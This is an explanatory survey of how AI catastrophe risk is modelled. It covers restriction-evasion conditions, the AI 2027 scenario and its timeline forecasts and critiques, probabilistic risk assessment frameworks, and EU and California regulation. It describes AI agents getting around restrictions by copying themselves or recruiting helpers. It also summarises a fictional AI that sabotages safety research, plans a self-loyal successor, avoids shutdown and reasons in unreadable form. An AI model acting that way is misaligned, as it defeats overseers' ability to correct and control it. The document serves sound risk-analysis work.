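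3. The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything.
4. Some outcomes represent human extinction.
5. The agent has at least one way around restrictions. It might recruit other agents, copy itself, interfere with restrictions that are part of its surroundings, or exploit something its designers did not know about.

In an example of the last condition, people tell a powerful robot to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade someone outside to work for it, build a helper that the order does not cover, or erase the chalk. A model that simply forbids the robot to cross the line leaves out these workarounds, which make the restriction unreliable.

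Kovarik and colleagues then considered whether experts could solve such a model, that is, find near-optimal strategies for the agent and prove them near-optimal. The real world meets all five conditions, but nobody can solve it. The many toy problems that experts can solve each fail at least one condition. The recommender diagram, for instance, reduces a person's opinions to a single node and has no outcome that represents extinction. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent can reach its own reward program, but it cannot dismantle the walls, and nobody can die.

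Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, so a model that meets all five may be too complicated to analyse. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which could cause the catastrophe the experiments were meant to study. Kovarik and colleagues concluded that the danger, if it exists, might be "invisible" to current scientific methods. They showed only that their own example environments that met the other conditions were not solvable, which leaves open whether someone could find a better model.

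They also suggested, in reply, dividing the question into parts that simpler models can handle. The work on reward tampering does this for one part. The difficulty is putting the parts back together. The agent in the grid accepts correction under the assumption that its reward program affects the world only through its actions. That assumption might fail among people who could read the program and respond to it, which is the situation the fifth condition describes.

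Another reply is that a critic can defeat the argument by refuting any one of its four premises. For example, a model built to test whether restrictions always fail would not need to represent extinction. Researchers can also learn from models they cannot solve. Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model that meets the five conditions could still be useful for experiments, though an agent that behaves well in a simulation may have missed strategies that a more capable one would find.

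A simple model can also correct a mistake in reasoning, even if the model is unrealistic. The grid shows that an agent with a fixed goal need not resist a change to that goal, and the second recommender graph shows how a proposed safeguard could fail. Both results give developers something specific to check before they rely on a design, though neither gives a probability of extinction.

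## AI 2027: a narrative with numerical forecasts behind it

The influence diagrams of an AI agent's incentives contain no companies, governments or dates. Scenarios can include all of these, but the ones from Wiener to Christiano had no model that readers could run to check how fast events would unfold. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells its story month by month and supports it with five research supplements.

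Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranked first on a forecasting leaderboard at RAND, an American think tank. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

### The story and its supplements

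OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AI systems that speed up AI research, and each system helps build the next. By January 2027, Agent-2 has tripled the pace at which the company improves its algorithms. China steals a copy in February. In March, Agent-3 surpasses the best human programmers, and by September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 also has goals that nobody intended. It holds back safety research that might expose it and plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

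Agent-3 finds signs of the sabotage, and a whistleblower leaks a memo about them. Government officials join the company's leaders on an oversight committee, which hears the case for shutting Agent-4 down, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, humans remain in control.

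AI 2027 adds dates, a budget and a rival to Good's intelligence explosion. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much computing power the companies will have, measured as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The scenario requires enough to train a system with 1,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and to run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) covers how well the companies protect their systems, how good AI becomes at hacking, and whether an AI could take control of its own servers. The other three supplements cover when the first superhuman coder arrives, how fast progress is after that, and what goals AI acquires.

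### From task length to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define a superhuman coder in *Timelines Forecast* as an AI that does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget. They forecast its arrival in two ways, the first of which extends a trend.

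1. Start from what AI can already do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes at a given success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. In early 2025, the best horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.
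3. Estimate how long the horizon takes to double. They settled on 4.5 months.
4. Decide whether this doubling time will change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% longer.
5. Add about four months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better systems than they release.

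The fourth step matters a great deal. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work, or 250 hours, takes about ten doublings. Going to ten years takes about 16.

| Horizon needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
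| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

Counting from March 2025, these results give dates from August 2027 to April 2031. They leave out the last step and any speedup from AI contributing to its own development. The forecasters' disagreement about the horizon shifts the date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last.

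The second method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which people and AI systems compete. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and projected that in 2026 AI would match the best humans given eight hours per task. Because those tasks are much tidier than real work at an AI company, the two forecasters also listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

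| Gap after RE-Bench (median, in months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

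A simulation adds the gaps together, then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up the research as it improves. The median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for wars, regulation and anything else outside the model, they gave 2030, 2028 and 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* attributes FutureSearch's extra year partly to the chance that governments intervene or companies suffer setbacks.

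Compared with Lifland, FutureSearch expected long tasks to be slightly easier and work without feedback to be three times as hard. *Comments on AI 2027* includes an objection to the method itself, that people keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the old ones. A respondent in the same discussion answered that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but conceded that people once made a similar mistake about chess. The "anything they overlooked" row is meant to cover such undiscovered gaps, but it has the least evidence behind it of any row.

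### From a coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and forecast what follows. For each later milestone, they estimate how many years human researchers would need to reach it without AI's help or more computing power for training. They then divide that time by a progress multiplier, which is how much faster algorithms improve with AI's help than without it.

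| Milestone | Human-only years to the next one | Multiplier | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 | 5 | assumed | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 | 25 | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every mental task | | 2,000 | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The multiplier rises during each stage. If it grows at a steady percentage rate from *a* to *b* as the work gets done, then *N* years of human research take

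*N* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

calendar years. That gives about five months for the first stage, four for the second and two for the third, close to the simulation's own medians. In total, 118 years of human research fit into less than a year. If all the multipliers were half as large, it would take twice as long.

Kokotajlo and Lifland set the multiplier at 5, even though the system makes coding about 100 times faster, because they reasoned that researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide which to try next. They estimated several gains, such as fewer wasted experiments and more freedom to concentrate chips on one project, and multiplied them to get 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same approach gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, but they rejected that as too high and used surveys of AI researchers instead.

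Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 25 partly because two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods multiply by the same 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one. That figure is based on a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at AI companies. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast with only the best researchers as with only median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that improving today's mix of researchers would capture half of that gain, which on a multiplicative scale is 2.5, since 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. The other surveys included an informal Twitter poll and a survey of five current or former AI company employees.

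Sceptics expect a shortage of chips to slow this down. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, replies in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use chips more efficiently, and that better algorithms have supplied about half of AI's scaling since 2020. This shows that algorithms matter, but not how far they can improve with a fixed number of chips. The supplement's wide ranges reflect this uncertainty. Its 80% range for the last stage runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years of human research, and its range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

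### What the numbers drive and what the authors chose

The two models determine roughly when things happen in the story and how quickly. They do not determine why Agent-4 turns against its makers. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, sets out six possibilities:

- AI follows its written instructions.
- It does what its developers meant, even where the instructions differ.
- It adopts a distorted version of either.
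- It pursues high scores in training.
- It pursues things that merely went along with high scores, such as knowledge or power.
- It acquires some other goal.

Kokotajlo gives arguments for and against each possibility, and for combinations of them, and says the team "had to make a specific choice" for the story. Agent-4 gets a mixture of drives, including doing more AI research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown, with almost no concern for people. Kokotajlo gave the possibilities rough probabilities, but he had no trend to extrapolate. A reader who has just studied a simulation of coding ability could easily trust the account of Agent-4's motives just as much.

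The team also chose to give the scenario two endings. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the branch point and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control, which took several attempts because the situation was already so bad. The fork has the shape of an event tree with one branch point, but the branches have no probabilities, and the team selected the two endings by different criteria. The team does not recommend either ending as a plan.

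The choices depend partly on the dates, though. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2030 instead of 2027, security might have improved, China might have more chips, and governments would have had three more years to write rules. The speed of takeoff might change too. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected few obstacles after March 2027 partly because most of the obstacles they could imagine would also have stopped the superhuman coder from arriving that early.

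### The curve that reaches infinity

The most thorough criticism of the timelines model is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through the model's roughly 300 lines of code. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, identifies the accelerating curve as a main target of the critique. The response's author had already run the simulation with the chance of acceleration set to about zero, because the curve looked suspicious.

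This is because 0.9ⁿ in the formula above shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so any number of doublings takes less than 45 months. The time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting value. Suppose that AI in early 2025 could manage only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, making it 60 times weaker. This would delay the 1.5-month horizon by 27 months with a constant doubling time, but by only seven months with shrinking doubling times. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and only slightly on how capable AI is today.

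The forecast also depends on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the ten-year horizon would arrive after 51 months instead of 37. Lifland and Jurkovic had little evidence for either rate. They noted that METR's doubling time was 3.5 months from 2024 onward, compared with 7 months since 2019, but acknowledged that the recent figure came from few data points.

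AI 2027 also gives a conceptual argument for shrinking doubling times, which is more convincing than the curve. For a person, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two, because someone who can plan a month's work and correct their own mistakes already has most of the skills for a longer project. An AI that learned those skills might handle tasks of almost any length, so an infinite horizon is not absurd in itself. But the argument applies to long tasks, and gives no reason for doubling times to start shrinking when tasks are 15 minutes long, let alone 15 seconds.

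Lifland largely accepted this last point. He wrote that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance of acceleration, and in an update dated May 2025 he made acceleration more likely as horizons grow. The same update took better account of diminishing returns to research, and this change had the largest effect. Together, the changes moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. titotal had written most of the critique before seeing the update, and thought most of its objections still applied.

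In their reply, the forecasters conceded that a graph they had publicised did not closely match a typical run of their model. They also dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and agreed that leaving RE-Bench out might be reasonable. But they still considered theirs the least bad model available. titotal wanted a strong theoretical justification or a good fit to past data before anyone based decisions on such a model. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* argued that this standard was too strict in places. People who must plan for AI will use some forecast, even if it is only a hunch, so a weak model can still help them, though it helps less if they mistake its output for a measurement.

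A clearer error was found later in the code for the second method. Halfway to a superhuman coder, AI was supposed to speed up research by a factor of 1.87 in a typical case, but a bug made the code use 3.06. This made the median about nine months earlier, a larger shift than any single change Lifland made to that method in May had caused. Readers could not find this kind of error in a narrative alone.

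### The dates since publication

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both the timelines and the takeoff models. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old timelines model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them, thanks to better evidence and modelling.

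The new model also predicts a different milestone, an "automated coder", which is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This is easier to picture than the old milestone of 30 copies working at 30 times human speed, but the change means the old and new dates are not exactly comparable.

According to a note that AI 2027 added in November 2025, the year in its title was the authors' most likely single year, and their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. If someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to each of the next two years, and spreads the remaining half over the following decades, the most likely year still has an 80% chance of being wrong. It would be unfair to a person with that forecast to call the scenario refuted if its events don't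 happen in 2027, but too generous to count it as a success if they happen in 2035.

### Scoring a story

Some parts of the scenario are easy to check because Kokotajlo and Lifland attached figures to the early chapters in footnotes. They predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. An existing agent had scored 38%, and a typical skilled person scores about 70%. For early 2026 they predicted 80% on OSWorld and 1.3 on RE-Bench. They also expected AI companies' revenues to triple during 2025.

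Scoring such predictions only as hits or misses discards most of the information in them. If the OSWorld score had reached 56% by mid-2025, the prediction would have failed, even though two-thirds of the predicted rise would have happened on time. Measuring the fraction of the rise that occurred shows whether progress is behind the scenario and by how much. It does not show whether the forecast was overconfident, because a single figure gives no range. The distributions in the supplements can be scored properly, but only after the milestones arrive or a good part of the range has passed.

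Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in 2021. According to AI 2027, that scenario correctly anticipated chatbots that reason step by step, American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, and got many other things wrong. This record is encouraging for a forecast made more than a year before ChatGPT, but the successes were chosen afterwards, and a success rate can't be calculated without also listing the failures.

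Even if every AI 2027 forecast for 2025 and 2026 proved correct, it would remain an open question whether more capable AI will stay obedient. The team made those forecasts mainly by extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test results. Someone who expects AI to become just as capable but remain obedient would make the same predictions for those years. The forecasts' accuracy is therefore weak evidence for either view over the other, although it can indicate how soon the question will be settled.

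### Detail and probability

Each detail added to a scenario is another condition that must hold, so a longer story is less likely to come true in full. But it often seems more believable, because each event explains the next. AI 2027 describes the theft of Agent-2 down to the number of servers involved (about 25, each leaking roughly 4% of the file), which makes the theft easier to imagine but no more likely.

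In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but says that working through specific events is useful even if any particular version is unlikely. The team found that they had to be more concrete in tabletop exercises than in ordinary discussions, and noticed connections they had missed.

The harm can also be more probable than the story, because other routes can lead to the same catastrophe, as in Sotala's disjunctive model. A reader can mistake a vivid but improbable story for a likely one, or wrongly dismiss the whole danger because that one story is improbable. Carlsmith's premises avoid part of this problem because each covers many possible courses of events, whereas a scenario describes only one.

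Readers can therefore judge how much a detail matters by asking what would change if it were false. AI 2027 specifies the type of contract between OpenBrain and the Defense Department, for instance, but acknowledges that the choice was made for concreteness. A different contract would not change the ending. A more important detail is that in March 2027, Agent-3 switches from reasoning in written English to reasoning in long strings of numbers that people cannot read. AI 2027 suggests substitutes that would serve the same purpose in the story, such as an efficient artificial language. But it also says that if AI systems still reason mostly in honest English when they begin to automate AI research, their developers will find it much easier to notice bad goals, and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

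## Probabilistic risk assessment and the rules that call for it

*AI 2027* follows one course of events to two endings. A company about to release an AI system instead needs to compare many possible harms, most of them less dramatic, and decide which to act on. Nuclear and aviation engineers do this with probabilistic risk assessment, which the *Reactor Safety Study* first applied on a large scale.

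The method works best when engineers know a system's parts well. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, cite an aviation requirement that a catastrophic failure have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can check this by flying one aircraft, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. But suppose an aircraft crashes only if three independent systems fail in the same hour, and tests show that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given hour. The chance of a crash is then

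0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

which is right at the limit. The calculation requires a list of the parts, a failure rate for each, and good evidence that they fail independently. The developers of a large language model lack all three.

### What carried over from other industries

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They wrote for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that performs at least as well as humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They selected ten techniques, starting from an international standard on risk assessment.

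| Step | Question | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What could go wrong? | Scenario analysis, fishbone method, typologies and taxonomies |
| Analysis | How could it happen, and how likely is it? | Causal mapping, Delphi technique, cross-impact analysis, bowtie, system-theoretic process analysis |
| Evaluation | Is the risk acceptable? | Checklists, risk matrices |

The fishbone method works backwards from a risk by repeatedly asking how it might occur. The Delphi technique collects and combines experts' forecasts, and cross-impact analysis also accounts for how the forecast events affect one another. System-theoretic process analysis is used to find ways a control could fail to have its intended effect. In the example of the coding agent, the reviewer might approve a command that is safe at the time of review but destructive by the time it runs. An analyst who lists only broken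 parts would miss this problem, because no part has broken.

Koessler and Schuett left out techniques for assessing hardware reliability, and suspected that fault trees and event trees would be too simple on their own. They argued that AI catastrophes involve interactions between technical, economic and political events as well as component failures. They strongly recommended only taxonomies, the Delphi technique and risk matrices. Most of what they took from nuclear power and aviation was therefore a way to organise expert judgement, not the failure-rate arithmetic that makes the aircraft calculation convincing. They also warned that the ten techniques would not be enough, and said that companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities as well.

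### From the system's properties to its hazards

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, turned this approach into a complete procedure. They accepted "a mediocre answer to the right question" and chose to cover many risks roughly instead of a few in depth.

They divide an AI system into "aspects" instead of parts. There are four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning;
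- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of computer security;
- affordances, the tools, access and surroundings that allow the system to act;
- impact domains, the areas of life where harm would occur, such as people's health or an ecosystem.

The assessors consider about 60 aspects one by one, or ten broader groups if they have less time. They imagine each at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask which new harms become possible. For example, the coding agent might be harmless on a test server but able to delete a week of orders once someone gives it access to the live database. Its skills are the same in both cases, so testing only its skills would not reveal the change.

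The assessors also ask whether harm could come from the system's competence, its incompetence or a mixture of the two. For example, an agent that plans well but overlooks side effects can carry out a dangerous plan effectively. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that competence is harder to assess than incompetence. Developers can measure how often a system makes errors in a given task, but they can't easily list everything harmful it might do well.

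Next, the assessors trace pathways forwards from an aspect, as in an event tree, and backwards from a harm, as in a fault tree. For instance, they would trace mass manipulation of the public back to a detailed understanding of psychology, which requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. To help them follow a harm through society, the framework lists "propagation operators", which are common ways for harms to spread, grow or change.

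### A biased diagnosis, from one patient to many

One of the framework's own examples begins with an AI system that helps to diagnose patients.

1. The system's diagnoses are biased against a particular group. The framework calls this skew.
2. Each wrong diagnosis does limited harm, but the harms add up as more patients pass through the system (accrual).
3. Other healthcare providers adopt similar models, which put the same group at a disadvantage everywhere (correlation).
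4. Medical practices adapt to the systems and come to rely on them (entrainment).
5. The health of vulnerable populations suffers.

A test of the system's accuracy covers only the first step. The third step matters most, because a patient with a wrong diagnosis can usually ask for a second opinion, but this safeguard fails if the second hospital uses a similar model. The coding agent example involved the same kind of shared blind spot on a much smaller scale. Assessors who trace the pathway forwards from a single hospital could easily miss this problem. If they start from a rise in deaths across a region and ask what could cause it, a model that many hospitals share is one of the first explanations to consider.

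The example has no numbers, but the framework explains how to add them. The assessors estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, as Carlsmith did with his premises. Suppose they give a 20% chance that within five years the system has a serious bias that testing has missed, a 50% chance that several large providers then use similar models, and a 20% chance that doctors then rely on the models too heavily to notice. The chance of the whole pathway is

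0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%.

If 1,000 people would die as a result, the assessors have a probability and a severity to enter in the next stage.

### Likelihood and severity in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose a band rather than defend a figure as precise as 2%. Likelihood has nine bands. The top one covers probabilities of at least 1 in 10, and most bands are ten times less likely than the one above. The six bands for severity begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for other harms, such as economic damage. These thresholds come from multiplying Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on) and rounding. The widening gaps reflect the idea that harms from AI can cascade to very different scales, but the sequence is a convention rather than a measurement.

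A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The biased diagnosis, with a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 and at least 700 deaths, gets a 6. It would have gotten a 4 if the assessors had stopped at one hospital, where a 20% chance of bias might lead to five deaths, instead of following the harm through society.

Bands make it easier for assessors to agree, since estimates of 2% and 5% can fall in the same band. But assessors can't simply combine the bands for individual steps. If each of three steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of the whole pathway lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, which covers three bands. To choose one, assessors need a more precise estimate for each step, or they have to use their judgement at the end.

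The conversion table can also put risks in the wrong order. The following three cases use the lowest value in each band.

| Deaths | Probability | Average number of deaths | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 in 10 | 70 | 7 |
| 3.5 million | 1 in 10,000 | 350 | 6 |
| 500 million | 1 in 100 million | 5 | 6 |

A company that dealt with the highest level first would address the risk averaging 70 deaths before the one averaging 350, and would treat the risks averaging 350 and 5 deaths as equally urgent. There may be good reasons not to rank risks by average deaths alone, but the table does not consistently give extra weight to the largest catastrophes either, since it ranks 3.5 million possible deaths below 700.

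### The report card

A report card shows the highest risk level the assessors found for each group of aspects and for the whole system. If team members' estimates still differ after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest well-justified estimate. The assessors can also sort the results into six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or a collapse in public health.

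Using the maximum prevents one serious pathway from being hidden by an average. However, a system with ten pathways at level 6 gets the same overall score as a system with one. The maximum also tends to rise as assessors think of more scenarios, so a careful team could make its system look more dangerous than a competitor's. Two further outputs help with these problems by counting the scenarios in each combination of bands and recording the assumptions and evidence behind each estimate. Anyone comparing two systems would need to read both outputs alongside the overall score.

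There is little evidence yet on how well the framework works in practice. In 2025 it was a spreadsheet in its first round of user testing, and Wisakanto and colleagues had not published a complete assessment of a real system. Experts who reviewed it liked that it divides complex scenarios into steps and traces pathways in both directions. In a comparison of methods, Wisakanto and colleagues rated probabilistic risk assessment high for covering threats to society but low for enforcing objectivity. The low rating seems fair, because two honest teams could fill in the same spreadsheet very differently.

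### Failures that nobody can list in advance

The main objection to using these methods for AI is that they require analysts to list the ways a system can fail. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, find out how often each one fails, and calculate the risk to the whole. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that neural networks do not divide up this way. Unlike the parts of a power grid, an AI system can also look for ways to reach its objective that its designers never considered. They compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it was running.

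The framework lists the system's properties instead of its failures. This helps because developers know which tools they have given an agent, even if they can't predict how it will use them. But dangerous behaviour often requires several properties together. Advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network could together allow a system to plan attacks that no two of them would make possible. Sixty properties form about 1,800 pairs and more than 34,000 groups of three. The framework therefore recommends that assessors look for dangerous groups of three or more among threats that people have already recorded or imagined, so the result again depends on somebody having thought of the failure.

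Analysts can sometimes avoid the list by showing that a system is unable to take a necessary step. If an attack requires skills that the system lacks, the attack is unlikely however many versions of it there are. Inability is hard to prove, though, because when testers fail to get a system to do something, they may simply not have found the right approach. Wisakanto and colleagues expect this to be common.

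System-theoretic process analysis is another way around the problem. It starts from a few outcomes that people want to avoid and the controls that should prevent them. Developers built those controls, so they can list them and ask how each might be ineffective. This is more manageable than listing everything an AI system might do, but it can't reveal a harm that nobody has thought of preventing.

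Touzet and colleagues studied how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations deal with their worst risks. All five industries combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet in specified circumstances however unlikely those circumstances are. If engineers can prove that a system can't cause a certain disaster, they don't need to list the ways it might. They can give such guarantees because they understand their own designs. AI developers lack a comparable understanding because they produce a system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well. Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. Until that research succeeds, AI risk assessment will have to rely more on probabilities than the five industries do, with much weaker data.

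### Pathways without numbers, numbers without pathways

Some researchers doubt that probability estimates are necessary. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin maps six risks, including cyberattacks, environmental damage and a sudden loss of control, without estimating their probabilities. For each, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps between them. For biological and chemical weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent and the consequence is mass injury and death.

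Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from one AI system or from several interacting. The right remedy depends on these dimensions. For example, checking customers' identities may help against a terrorist, while an accident calls for an investigation into its cause. Such a map may be enough to begin with for a company that has no safeguards, but like a scenario without numbers, it can't rank the pathways or the safeguards.

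Touzet and colleagues find the opposite fault in most published estimates of AI risk, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These estimates largely measure what an AI model can do. A high score on a test of hacking skills is a reason for concern, but it is only an input to a risk model. Estimating the harm also requires considering who would use the AI model, which targets they would choose and how well those targets could defend themselves. Without a pathway to guide them, researchers also tend to measure whatever is easiest.

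An example from Wisakanto and colleagues shows how a test result can fit into a pathway. Testers who try to get around a model's safety filter succeed 30% of the time. This is evidence about one step, but it is not yet the probability of that step, because a real attacker can try more than once. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%.

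If the filter reliably blocks 70% of attackers and lets the others through, extra attempts make no difference and the figure stays at 30%. If a company publishes only the test result, readers can't tell which of these applies. Touzet and colleagues conclude that researchers should combine scenario building with risk estimation, so that the scenario determines what to measure. Their colleagues later did this in models of cybercrime.

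### What the EU and California ask for

Lawmakers began to ask for risk assessments before researchers had agreed on how to do them. According to CSET, the Georgetown research centre, the European Commission released its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to providers of the most advanced models.

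Measure 3.3 of that chapter covers risk modelling, which the Code, as quoted by Chin, defines as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk from a model could become real. This is very close to what Chin does, and the definition does not mention probabilities. Those come in a separate part of the analysis. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, companies that sign the Code commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, and should use their risk modelling to help design their tests. The Code therefore calls for joining the two halves that Touzet and colleagues found separated in practice.

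The Code expects signatories to use methods that are often "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Decades of practice have given that phrase a fairly clear meaning in nuclear power, but an AI company could reasonably argue that the state of the art is a flowchart, a spreadsheet of bands or a Bayesian network. The Code, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires each signatory to adopt a framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable, but there is no agreed number of deaths or probability that counts as acceptable.

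California's law is binding but asks for less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date it takes effect. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for certain developers of the most advanced models:

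- publish a framework for managing the risks;
- publish a report before making a new model available to others;
- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- report critical safety incidents.

According to the summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the assessments sent to the state cover risks from a large developer's internal use of its models. Internal use matters because an AI system can cause harm before its developer releases it. The developer's published framework must also describe how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practices, but this requirement does not prescribe a method. An analysis written for the California State Assembly before the bill passed described it as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

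Neither set of rules specifies how a company should turn a test result into a probability of harm. Touzet and colleagues, writing after both had appeared, found that published scenarios usually dealt with a single kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and rarely covered every step from hazard to harm. They suggest one arrangement in which regulators require developers to model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Society would still have to choose the limits. Without them, one company could call a risk acceptable because it estimates the probability of harm at 1 in 10,000, and another because its AI model couldn't perform dangerous tasks in a test. A regulator would have no common scale for comparing the two.

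## Bayesian networks of AI-enabled cybercrime

Estimating risk in dollars could give regulators the common scale they lack. In December 2025, SaferAI, the research organisation behind Touzet and colleagues' paper, published nine models that estimate the yearly damage from cyberattacks in dollars, first without AI and then with it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The models measure uplift, the increase in a risk, or in one factor of it, from using AI. Cybercrime suits this approach better than most AI risks because attacks are common, and police forces and security companies publish figures on them.

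### Four factors and six steps

Each model covers one kind of attack by one kind of attacker on one kind of target. The attackers range from amateurs who spend up to $1,000 on an operation to the best cyber units of leading states. The targets range from small firms to electricity companies and weapons manufacturers. Every model multiplies the same four factors to get the expected damage in a year.

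In an invented case, 20 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. That gives 4 successes and $4 million of damage a year before AI raises all four factors.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 29% |
| Attempts per attacker | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 13% |
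| Chance of success | 4% | 8% | 2 | 50% |
| Damage per success | $1m | $1.1m | 1.1 | 7% |
| Expected damage a year | $4m | $15.84m | 3.96 | |

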